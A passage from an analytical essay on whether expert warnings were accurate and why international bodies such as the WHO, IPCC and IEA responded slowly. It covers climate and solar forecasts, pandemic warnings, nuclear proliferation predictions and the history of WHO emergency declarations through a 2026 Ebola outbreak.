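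The most direct way to apply this to warnings is a pre-agreed trigger, a measurable condition that sets off a measure chosen beforehand. In the Southern Ethiopian example, donors could agree that a forecast of crisis above 13% releases the $209 million for early action. Nobody would then have to defend the payment or persuade a reluctant treasury while the animals were dying. The money would already have to be in a standing fund, because otherwise the trigger would only lead to another appeal for money. The forecasters would also have to be independent, because governments that disliked the payment could otherwise press them to lower the forecast.

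Triggers also have drawbacks. Thresholds work better for familiar hazards with long records than for new ones, and a badly chosen condition can block action, as the data requirements for declaring a famine sometimes do. Eijking (2026) argues in *Time frames* that expertise produced to meet a demand for timely knowledge differs in substance from other expertise, and sees a risk that rapid-response arrangements weaken the checks on experts' overconfidence.

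Sceptics can also draw their best reply from the research on institutional design. If states design institutions to suit themselves, they probably wanted the WHO to have weak powers and the Biological Weapons Convention to have no inspectorate. The food reserve that governments refused in 1946 would have been a standing fund. Where states do accept binding rules, they often add escape clauses that let a member suspend its obligations when something unexpected happens, such as an emergency.

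Koremenos and colleagues themselves insist that a rule works only if the members who must enforce it have a reason to do so. Barrett imposes the same condition in his model and finds that large groups often cannot meet it. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states generally value future dealings enough to support cooperation, but Barrett shows that even very patient states may fail to cooperate if there are many of them.

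### What the evidence on design shows

Lall tested whether independence improves performance. He took performance ratings of 53 organizations from assessments by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments, and surveyed officials at each one. An organization scored higher for independence if its staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the agenda, if its members decided by majority vote, and if it had income from sources other than governments. He scored each organization's independence twice, once on its written rules and once on what happened in practice.

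The scores for independence on paper and independence in practice were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.35. Each extra point on the six-point scale for independence in practice was associated with a performance rating about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for the organization's age, size and field offices. For independence on paper, the increase was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

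The FAO and the World Food Programme (WFP), which delivers food aid, show the difference. Each has about 4,000 staff and nearly every country as a member, and the founders of both gave the staff wide powers. At the FAO, committees of government delegates took over the drafting of policy, and members almost always decide by consensus, although the constitution calls for majority votes. WFP staff kept their powers and used them during the Cold War to push through projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies, even though the United States, the largest donor, informally opposed them. The WFP has one of the best ratings in Lall's data and the FAO one of the worst.

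Lall attributes an organization's real independence to alliances with outside bodies that share its aims and have the resources to defend it, and to technical work that governments find hard to second-guess. Treaty drafters can only partly create these conditions. His findings count against both the expectation that a new treaty clause will free an organization from its members and the idea that independent staff are the main danger.

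Causation could run the other way if governments give more freedom to organizations that already perform well. Lall tried to rule this out by using the technical difficulty of an organization's work as an indirect measure of its independence. He got similar results but advises caution. The ratings measure results, cost-effectiveness and openness to different groups, so an organization could score well and still react slowly to a warning.

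There is less direct evidence on speed. Heidi Hardt's book *Time to React* (2014) covers 61 peace operations that four regional organizations launched between 1991 and 2009, and draws on interviews with 50 ambassadors. Hardt measured the time from a request by the host government or the UN to the operation's start. The African Union took 3.8 months on average, and the European Union took 6 despite having far more money and troops. The Global Observatory reviewed the book in *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014).

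She attributes the gap to informal habits. African Union ambassadors settled differences in corridors and over dinner, while their EU counterparts sat through formal meetings. Friendships also mattered. After Kosovo declared independence in 2008, Serbia threatened to end a mission there run by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Serbia's ambassador had become friends with colleagues at a regular lunch for women ambassadors, and she kept arguing against her own government until the mission was saved.

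If Hardt is right, trust among the people making the decision does more for speed than money or formal procedure, and ambassadors do more than carry out instructions. Her comparison is weaker than her numbers suggest, though. As the review points out, she did not separate large armed missions from those with a few civilian advisers, which are much easier to approve. A force that arrives quickly without enough rifles may also be worse than one that arrives later. Four organizations are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about culture.

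Until recently, researchers had no common way to compare how quickly international organizations respond to crises. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) proposes timing how long an organization takes to recognize a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out, and applies this method to the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Without such timings for many crises, the rival explanations for delay have to be tested case by case.

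### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations give different answers to five questions that the historical cases can help to settle.

- Were the forecasts good? If experts were often wrong or vague, waiting was partly reasonable. If they were right and governments had read them, weak signals explain little, and the cause lies in officials' fear of blame or in governments' interests.
- Did faster formal alarms help? Supporters of pre-agreed triggers expect an earlier declaration to bring earlier action. If governments are the obstacle, a shorter decision lag should mostly produce a longer response lag, and countries should move according to their own exposure, whatever the organization declares.
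- Did the power to inspect help? If doubt caused the delay, inspectors' evidence should shorten it. If governments' interests decide, inspectors will find breaches sooner, but punishment will still depend on whether the accused has powerful friends.
- Does consensus help or hinder? The IPCC's line-by-line approval makes its findings hard to dismiss but slow to agree. Lall counts majority voting as a sign of independence, yet Hardt's ambassadors reached consensus quickly when they knew and trusted each other, so the effect may depend on how members negotiate.
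- Do only disasters move governments? Governments agreed on rules for reporting nuclear accidents within months of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, but they protected the ozone layer without a comparable catastrophe. If disasters are necessary, better forecasting will save few lives. If low costs or well-designed penalties can take their place, governments can act on a warning alone.

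## Were the forecasts accurate?

The fairest way to judge whether experts saw dangers coming is to check forecasts that were published in advance and specific enough to be proved wrong.

Predicting a danger's type, its size and its timing takes three separate skills. A scientist may correctly expect a new respiratory disease without knowing how many people it will kill or when it will arrive. Governments can fund vaccine research knowing only the type of danger, but they need some idea of its size to decide how much to spend, and an approximate date before they close schools or borders.

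The IPCC has the longest record of forecasts precise enough to score. The WHO and a board it helped set up published warnings before COVID-19. The best-known forecasts for technology come from the International Energy Agency, and those for nuclear weapons come from an American president.

### Global warming

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected that the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C, if governments did little to limit emissions. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared this projection and 16 others with the temperatures that followed. Fourteen of the 17 came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and the other three came from the first three IPCC reports. The main count excluded the IPCC's 2007 report because ten years of data are too few to tell a trend from natural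 variation.

One study compared 17 warming projections with observations, following each from its publication to 2017, or to its last year if that came sooner. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

The IPCC's 1990 projection overestimated the rate of warming by a little more than a third, though the actual rate was still within the IPCC's range, near the bottom. The projection scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no warming.

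A projection can miss because the model gets the climate wrong or because people emit more or less than its makers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues used radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. They divided each model's warming by its change in forcing and multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

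implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.8 watts per square metre of extra forcing, and the world warmed by 0.6°C from 1.2 watts. The projected warming was 50% too high, but both sets of figures imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling of CO2. The model correctly calculated how much the climate warms for a given forcing, and the error came entirely from its assumptions about emissions.

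On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations. Five that had failed now passed, including one by the economist William Nordhaus and three by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues, and one that had passed now failed.

| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 1977 | Too high | Match |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | Too high | Match |
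| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | Too high | Match |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | Too high | Match |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 2a | Too low | Match |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | Too low | Too low |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | Too low | Too high |
| Mitchell, 1970 | Match | Too high |
| The other nine, including all three from the IPCC | Match | Match |

Mitchell's projection got the temperature right because two errors cancelled out. Like other models of the 1970s, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts immediately to extra forcing, which ignores the heat that the oceans absorb and makes the model too sensitive. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. Hansen's scenario C failed because its forcing barely changed after 2000, and the method works poorly when forcing differs that much from reality.

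The IPCC's 1990 projection looks better after correcting for forcing, which it assumed would rise 55% faster than it did. If the projection overestimated warming by about 37%, it showed about 12% less warming per unit of forcing than actually occurred. The scientists slightly underestimated the climate's response, and the overestimate of warming came from the emissions they assumed.

This correction is a fair way to judge scientists, because no climate modeller can predict the world economy. But nobody can make it until afterwards, so it doesn't help a government that wants to know in advance how warm 2020 will be. Hansen called scenario B the most plausible of his three and included it in his 1988 testimony to Congress. It overestimated the warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from methane and from halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. The Montreal Protocol restricted many halocarbons,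 so part of the forecast probably failed because governments acted on a different warning, about the ozone layer.

The count has other weaknesses. A short record makes a match easier because the uncertainty is wider. The score of the IPCC's 2001 projection, for example, could lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98. Hansen's three scenarios described different futures, so they could hardly all match the actual temperature. The models also give air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperature at sea, which makes the models' warming trends look about 7% too high. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic bias towards too much or too little warming. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists including a co-author of the study, concluded that the present rate of warming is "pretty much what past climate models projected". That summary is generous if ten of the 17 projections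 passed, but fair if 14 did.

Models that forecast a few decades of warming accurately may still be wrong about centuries. According to *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a new system for scoring climate models, observed warming greatly narrows the range of estimates for the next several decades, but the eventual long-term response remains very uncertain. It therefore scores models on recent changes and on three past climates, the oldest from 127,000 years ago. Tests like that of Hausfather and colleagues have been possible only decades after a projection, when newer models had replaced the old ones. Governments in 1990 had a good forecast of warming but no track record to judge it by.

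### Sea level

Sea-level forecasts have a similar record. According to heise online's *Climate change*, which covers work by two Tulane University researchers, the IPCC's second report in 1996 gave 8 cm as the most likely rise over the following three decades, and satellites have measured 9 cm. Torbjörn Törnqvist, who led the comparison, said in Tulane's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* that the researchers were "quite amazed" at how good such early projections were.

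A coastal planner who checked only the total would miss a larger error in the forecast for melting ice sheets. The IPCC underestimated their contribution by 2 cm, so its figures for everything else must have been about 1 cm too high. Ice sheets hold far more water than any other source of sea-level rise, and an error of 2 cm in three decades could grow much larger if melting speeds up.

Planners also need to know what will happen on their own coast. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* checked the projections in the IPCC's fifth report against satellite data for 2007 to 2022. After most of the natural variation was removed, the projections agreed with the observations, within a 90% confidence interval, over 96% of the ocean's area. This time they tended to overestimate the water added by melting ice and other sources on land. Fifteen years is a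 short test, but the IPCC has now both underestimated and overestimated the contribution from ice, which counts against the idea that it always exaggerates or is always too cautious.

### Disease X and the 2019 warning

In February 2018, experts met in Geneva to update the WHO's list of diseases that most urgently needed new vaccines and treatments. WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018) describes how they chose. The WHO asked more than 90 experts to propose two diseases each, and they helped cut the proposals to a short list. A committee then removed diseases that already had large programmes and compared the rest on 29 factors, such as how easily a disease spreads between people and how often it kills.

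Seven of the eight entries on the final list were known diseases, including Ebola, Zika, and the coronavirus diseases MERS and SARS. The eighth, Disease X, stood for the possibility of a serious epidemic caused by a "pathogen currently unknown to cause human disease" (WHO, quoted by PreventionWeb). Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told CNN (2018) that experience showed the next threat was more often than not one that nobody had anticipated.

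COVID-19 fitted the description of Disease X less than two years later. But the forecast could hardly have been wrong, because any new epidemic disease would have confirmed it. Disease X was meant to encourage research useful against many diseases, so it did not need to be specific.

The better evidence of foresight is an entry that the committee left off its final list. The short list included "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases (such as SARS)", but the committee preferred to name single diseases instead of families, so the only coronaviral diseases on the final list were MERS and SARS. Other dangerous coronaviruses went into a second group that needed more research and careful monitoring. COVID-19 came from a close relative of the SARS virus, so the experts had identified the right family, which could have proved wrong, but they had not put it in the top group.

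The list did not rank diseases by how likely they were to break out next. It excluded influenza, the usual candidate for a pandemic, because influenza already had research programmes. The committee also discussed monkeypox, which was not on the short list, and stressed its risks. The WHO declared emergencies over the disease, now called mpox, in 2022 and 2024.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group that the WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, went further and estimated the possible toll. In *A World at Risk*, published in September 2019, it warned of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving, highly lethal respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy.

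Both figures came from the influenza of 1918, which killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8% of the world's population. The same share in 2019 would have been more than 200 million people, so the board's range assumed a much less deadly pandemic. The economic figure was based on a World Bank estimate that a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 would cost $3 trillion, or up to 4.8% of output.

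COVID-19 killed fewer people than the board feared. The WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, less than a third of the board's lower figure. The board's economic estimate was closer, and perhaps too low. World output shrank by about 3% in 2020, when forecasters had expected it to grow by about 3%, a shortfall of roughly 6%. These comparisons can't prove the board wrong, because it described a possible pandemic without estimating its probability. It correctly identified the type of danger, a fast-spreading respiratory disease, and its figures were of the right order of magnitude.

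The board gave no date for a pandemic. It set targets for governments to meet by September 2020, when the pandemic was already more than half a year old. The missing date reflects a weakness of the science more than of the board. By the board's count, the WHO tracked 1,483 epidemic events in 172 countries between 2011 and 2018, and it declared three international public health emergencies in that time, over polio, Ebola and Zika. When only about one event in 500 leads to an emergency, nobody can predict years ahead which one will.

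### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, has badly underestimated how fast solar power would spread. Between 2002 and 2010, its annual flagship report, the *World Energy Outlook*, projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015. The world added 50, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Unearthed, the journalism arm of the campaign group Greenpeace.

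Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted the IEA's solar projections against actual installations since 2002 and called them too conservative, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*. The main scenario of the 2018 outlook projected that yearly additions would decline to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2024 the world added 593 gigawatts, according to three researchers at LUT University in Finland, who summarized their study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022 in pv magazine. They found that the IEA had projected total energy demand fairly accurately but had greatly underestimated the growth of solar. They favour a much larger role for solar than the IEA does, but the gap between projected and actual installations doesn't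 depend on that preference.

Part of the cause was the forecasting method. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each new outlook started from the latest actual figure and then kept yearly installations nearly constant. If installations grow by 30% a year but the forecast keeps them flat, they will be 3.7 times the forecast after five years and almost 14 times after ten. Updating the starting point every year makes the next forecast look reasonable but doesn't correct the assumption that installations will stay flat.

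The IEA replies to critics in *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) that "none of the scenarios in the WEO are a forecast." Each scenario shows what would follow from certain policies, which governments can change. Climate models scored better under the same argument, that a model should be judged on its calculations and not on its assumptions about what people will do. The argument deserves weight, since many governments did strengthen their support for solar after the early outlooks.

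But Hausfather and colleagues could replace the assumed forcing with the real one and show that most of the errors disappeared. A similar defence of the solar scenarios would have to show that the model gives the right figures when it is run with the policies governments actually adopted. The IEA's own market reports, which the agency does call forecasts, suggest that the model would still fall short. *Renewable electricity*, part of the IEA's 2026 report on renewables, gives such a forecast to 2031. In May 2021 the IEA raised its six-month-old forecast for wind and solar growth by 25%, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021). The largest revision was for China, where developers were building more projects without subsidies than the IEA had expected. There the IEA had misjudged the economics of solar as well as government policy.

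Private forecasters also underestimated solar growth. In 2019 BloombergNEF, a research firm, expected the world to install 124 to 157 gigawatts of solar in 2021, and it later raised that range to 160 to 209, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Another firm, Wood Mackenzie, expected installations to stay at or below 125 gigawatts a year through 2024, but they passed that level in 2020. These firms sell forecasts to investors and have no member governments to please, so political pressure can't fully explain why the IEA's forecasts were too low.

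*IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reported in November that the IEA's latest forecast is 3.6 terawatts of new solar between 2026 and 2031. Over six years, that averages 600 gigawatts a year, almost exactly what the world installed in 2024, so the IEA is again forecasting flat annual installations. The LUT researchers expect the market to reach 1,000 gigawatts a year before 2030. The IEA may be nearer the truth this time, because total renewable capacity additions are dipping in 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026*. If the IEA keeps predicting that growth will stop, it will eventually be right, but governments that planned around its earlier outlooks would have been unprepared for most of the growth.

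### Nuclear weapons

The best-known forecast of nuclear proliferation, by contrast, was too high. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten by 1970, "unless we are successful", and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also said there could be 25 in the 1970s. By the end of 1975, China had joined the original four and India had tested a device that it called peaceful. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, probably had them too, which would make seven. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them, and three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons left on their territory.

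People disagree about why Kennedy's forecast of nuclear proliferation failed. Some think he and his advisers counted the countries that could build a bomb and paid too little attention to how few wanted one. Others think the fear was justified, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American promises to defend allies, and pressure on governments tempted to build a bomb kept the forecast from coming true.

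The treaty deserves only limited credit for the low number of nuclear powers, because it came into force in March 1970. By then, Kennedy's forecast implied six new nuclear powers, but there was only one, or two counting Israel. The success Kennedy had in mind was a ban on nuclear tests, and he got only a partial one. The August 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and France and China did not sign it. The number of nuclear powers stayed low anyway, which suggests that his estimate was too high from the start.

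Several of the predicted nuclear powers probably never appeared because prevention worked, and many of the others because forecasters misjudged what governments wanted. Prevention clearly worked in South Korea and Taiwan, which had weapons programmes in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure. Sweden spent years studying a bomb and gave it up largely because it doubted that the weapon was worth the cost. Canada had the skills early and never tried to build one. Nobody can measure prevention as precisely as scientists measure climate forcing, so correcting the forecasts for it cannot show exactly how much each explanation contributed.

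### The value of a warning without a date

The experts were best at identifying the type of danger and worst at predicting when it would occur. They predicted the size of physical changes fairly well, but did badly on the size of changes that depend on people's choices. The cost-loss rule shows that not knowing the date matters less when precautions are cheap.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board asked donors to supply the WHO's emergency fund with $100 million a year. If a fund of this size reduced the damage from a $3 trillion pandemic by just 1%, it would save $30 billion. It would then be worth paying for if the chance of such a pandemic were above about 0.33% a year ($100 million divided by $30 billion), or once in 300 years. The 1918 influenza pandemic had happened only a century earlier. Governments did not need to know the year of the next pandemic, or its death toll to within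 a factor of three, to see that the money was well spent.

The reasoning doesn't extend to closing borders or schools, which is so disruptive that a government needs evidence of a particular outbreak first. Weak signals can therefore excuse hesitation in the first weeks of an epidemic, but not the lack of preparation before it. The board found that governments had not implemented, or had implemented poorly, many of the recommendations made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic. In 2018 only a third of countries had the capacities that the International Health Regulations require for detecting and responding to outbreaks.

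## Did earlier health alarms bring earlier responses?

The WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) to tell governments when to act. It has done so nine times since the power took effect in 2007. If governments respond poorly mainly because alarms come late, the quickest declarations should have led to the best outcomes.

| Emergency | First warning to the WHO | Declaration | Decision lag |
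|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza A (H1N1) | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 days |
| Polio | No single date | 5 May 2014 | Not measurable |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Zika and linked disorders | 1 December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 62 days |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
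| Mpox, worldwide | 13 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 71 days |
| Mpox, Central Africa | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 265 days |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days |

The outcomes do not fit that pattern. The 2026 epidemic had the shortest lag and is the second-deadliest Ebola outbreak on record. The lag was longest in eastern Congo, where vaccination had begun eleven months before the alarm.

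Some dates of first warning depend on judgment. For Zika, the table counts from a regional alert about neurological disorders, but counting from the May 2015 alert about Zika in Brazil would lengthen the lag to almost nine months. For mpox in Central Africa, it counts from a WHO bulletin about sexual transmission of the deadlier strain in Congo. Polio has no start date because it was an old disease that had begun to spread again. The committee assessed it in April 2014 and the WHO declared the emergency in May, according to *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014*.

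### SARS in 2003

The WHO's best-known success, against severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), came before it could declare a PHEIC. SARS, caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China had no duty to report it because it was not on the old regulations' short list of diseases. David Heymann, who led the WHO's work on communicable diseases during the outbreak, told the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that some countries kept quiet even about listed diseases to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies.

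China reported 305 cases of the disease later named SARS to the WHO on 11 February 2003. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and a travel warning three days later. From April it advised people to postpone trips to places including Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto. The WHO had no clear authority under its rules to do this, and it withdrew the advice on Toronto after a week of protests from Canada.

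On 5 July the WHO announced that the outbreak was over, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. The detection lag was about three months and the decision lag 29 days. Governments were isolating patients and tracing contacts within weeks of the alert. The detection lag did the most harm, because the virus had already left China by the time anyone outside understood the danger. But SARS was easier to stop than most respiratory diseases because patients rarely infected others before they were visibly ill, so isolation worked even after a late start.

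### Influenza in 2009 and the charge of overreaction

The procedure for declaring the first PHEIC, over H1N1 influenza in 2009, went smoothly. The Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, and the Director-General declared an emergency the same day. The committee's first proposal was that countries look harder for unusual outbreaks of influenza-like illness, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. In June the WHO announced a pandemic, and many governments ordered vaccine for much of their population.

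The 2009 H1N1 virus turned out to be mild for most people, and large stocks of vaccine went unused. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger and hiding its advisers' links with drug companies. The WHO did withhold the names of its emergency committee's members until the emergency ended. In 2011 an outside review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg criticized this secrecy but found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions.

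Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and a later estimate put the true figure between about 150,000 and 575,000. Even the upper figure is within the range of an ordinary influenza year, though the victims were much younger. The alarm fit the legal test for an international emergency, which concerns an unusual event that may spread between countries, and the virus reached almost all of them. But the forecast of severity was wrong, and that forecast drove the spending.

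Under the cost-loss rule, it could still have been sensible to buy vaccine before anyone knew how severe the disease would be. But vaccination began only in September, five months after the declaration, and in much of the northern hemisphere most doses arrived too late for the autumn wave. The response lag mattered most, because manufacturers needed months and a faster decision could have saved only days.

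### West African Ebola in 2014

Ebola probably infected its first West African victim, a child in Guinea, in December 2013. Laboratories identified the virus in March 2014, and the WHO published the official notification on 23 March. On 31 March the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which was treating patients in Guinea, warned that the epidemic's geographical spread was unprecedented. A WHO spokesman disagreed the next day and called the outbreak relatively small. On 21 June MSF said that the epidemic was out of control and that its teams could do no more.

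The committee first met on 6 August, and the declaration came two days later. By then, the number of reported cases had roughly tripled since MSF's June warning, from about 530 to 1,700. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails in which WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that it might anger the affected countries or damage their economies. This is compatible with Honigsbaum's explanation that the influenza episode had made the organization wary.

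Large-scale help came about six weeks after the alarm. The United States announced a military deployment on 16 September, and the UN set up a special mission three days later. Cases had roughly tripled again by then, to more than 5,000. The epidemic eventually reached more than 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths.

The decision lag mattered most here because it was long, the warnings were explicit, and the WHO's reassurance gave governments a reason to hold back. But an earlier declaration might have gained less time than critics suppose, since donors could have acted on MSF's public appeals without waiting for the WHO.

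Help also depended on people accepting it. Olayinka Stephen Ilesanmi, a doctor who served with an African Union mission in Sierra Leone, recalls in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) that some families buried relatives secretly despite the warnings because they did not trust the people warning them.

### Eastern Congo, 2018–19

In the next large Ebola epidemic, responders moved quickly, but the formal alarm came late. The Congolese government announced the outbreak on 1 August 2018, and responders began using a new vaccine a week later. The Emergency Committee advised against declaring an emergency in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019.

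By the June meeting the disease had reached Uganda. The committee called the outbreak extraordinary and accepted that it was spreading internationally, but still declined to recommend a declaration, partly because it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. It also debated the possible side effects of a declaration, and the Director-General worried about travel and trade restrictions. In July, after a case in Goma, a city of two million, the committee recommended a declaration. Members said it would also make the world take notice.

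The emergency declaration did bring money, with the World Bank announcing up to $300 million a week later. But weekly cases had peaked in April, three months before the declaration, and the epidemic ended in June 2020 after about 3,470 cases. The longest decision lag in the table therefore probably mattered less than attacks on health workers and public distrust, which slowed work in the field regardless of the declaration.

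### COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China picked up a notice from Wuhan about pneumonia of unknown cause. The 15-member Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January, as one of its members recounts in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020). On the first day it had too little information from China to decide. On the second it split almost evenly and concluded that declaring an emergency would be premature. It complained that the rules forced a yes-or-no choice. A week later, with cases in more countries, it advised a declaration and the Director-General made one.

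Jee writes that one purpose of the alarm was to make countries with weak health systems prepare quickly, but several of the countries that prepared too slowly were rich. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020. The panel gave much more weight to what followed, calling February a lost month in which most governments waited to see what would happen instead of trying to contain the virus.

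The WHO's daily reports allow a rough comparison of the two delays. They listed 82 cases outside China on 30 January, the day of the declaration, and about 37,400 on 11 March, when the Director-General first described the outbreak as a pandemic. Cases grew about 450-fold in those 41 days, doubling roughly every 4.6 days, although some of the rise came from wider testing. At that rate, they would have grown about threefold in the eight days between 22 and 30 January.

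Countries received the same alarm on the same day but reacted very differently. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, a month before the WHO declared an emergency, and recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. South Korea, which had 186 cases of the coronavirus disease MERS in 2015, approved a test within days of the declaration. Italy imposed a national lockdown only on 9 March, after its hospitals had begun to fill. Taiwan is an island, which made border control easier, but recent experience of a similar disease seems to have mattered more than the timing of the WHO's decision, and the most harmful delay was in countries' responses to the alarm.

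### Mpox in 2022 and 2024

In May 2022 the United Kingdom reported mpox, a relative of smallpox, in people who had not travelled to Africa. The WHO's emergency committee advised against declaring an emergency in June, when there were about 3,000 cases in 47 countries. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. The Director-General declared an emergency anyway on 23 July, with more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee.

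Britain and the United States had already begun offering smallpox vaccine from their stocks to the men at highest risk, many of whom were reducing their number of sexual partners. Cases peaked in August. A declaration in June might have led some governments to act a few weeks earlier, but the countries with vaccine had little need for one.

Doctors had known of mpox in Central and West Africa since 1970, but the region received almost none of the vaccine. The WHO declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024, a day after the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) declared its own. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (2026) treats the addition of continental declarations as a pivotal change, partly because the WHO's committees have drawn so much criticism. Vaccination in Congo began on 5 October, 52 days after the WHO's declaration, but by then other countries had held effective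 vaccines in their stockpiles for years.

### How the committees reasoned

Inconsistent reasoning by the committees could explain some of the variation in how long decisions took. Mullen and colleagues found that the Zika committee recommended declaring an emergency without mentioning international spread or the need for a coordinated response. A few months later, the yellow fever committee identified both a risk to other countries and a need for more international support, but did not recommend declaring an emergency. They also note that the MERS committee met ten times and never called the disease extraordinary, although the virus was new.

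*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025) extended the analysis to 101 statements issued between April 2009 and November 2023. The average statement grew from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to work through all three legal criteria and explain how its members had reached their views. The study also found that committees cited the need to hold the world's attention as a reason to declare or continue an emergency, although the regulations do not list that reason.

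The two studies disagree about the first case. Mullen and colleagues recorded that the 2009 committee considered influenza extraordinary, while the later study did not find the word in the decision to declare. The original statement was only 217 words long, so readers had to infer much of the reasoning. Both studies rely on published statements, and a committee may have argued more carefully in private.

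Longer explanations do not necessarily lead to earlier decisions. The mpox committee that explained its advice best was the one the Director-General overruled. Not all refusals to declare an emergency were mistakes. Committees considered ten events up to 2023, and seven were declared emergencies. The other three, MERS, yellow fever in 2016 and a smaller Ebola outbreak in western Congo in 2018, did not become global disasters. In western Congo the committee judged that the response was already rapid and comprehensive, and the outbreak ended within three months after 54 cases.

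### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

The WHO raised its fastest alarm over an epidemic that had already been spreading for about three months. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine or treatment. It had caused only two known outbreaks before, in Uganda in 2007 and Congo in 2012, killing 30% to 50% of patients.

Possible warnings had been circulating since March. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, described four that their surveillance programme had picked up in the region:

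- a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, a province of eastern Congo, on 9 March, whose laboratory results nobody published;
- a fatal bleeding illness in Kasaï, far to the west, on 10 March, with a negative Ebola test;
- 35 unexplained illnesses and five deaths in Burundi, reported on 30 March, with negative tests for more than 200 pathogens;
- three suspected cases in South Sudan on 22 April, which also tested negative.

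Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any of these clusters were part of the epidemic. Undiagnosed clusters are common in the region, and the one that became an epidemic stood out mainly because it kept growing. This is Wohlstetter's problem of telling signals from noise, except that better laboratories could have told them apart.

The first known suspected patient, a health worker in Ituri province in north-eastern Congo, fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the province, where four health workers had died within four days. A provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola kit, and all were negative, according to the WHO's first outbreak bulletin (2026). The kit was designed for the more common Zaire species and could not detect the Bundibugyo species.

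The only laboratory in Congo that could identify this virus was in Kinshasa, 1,700 kilometres away. It found Ebola in eight samples on 15 May, and sequencing identified the species. Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day.

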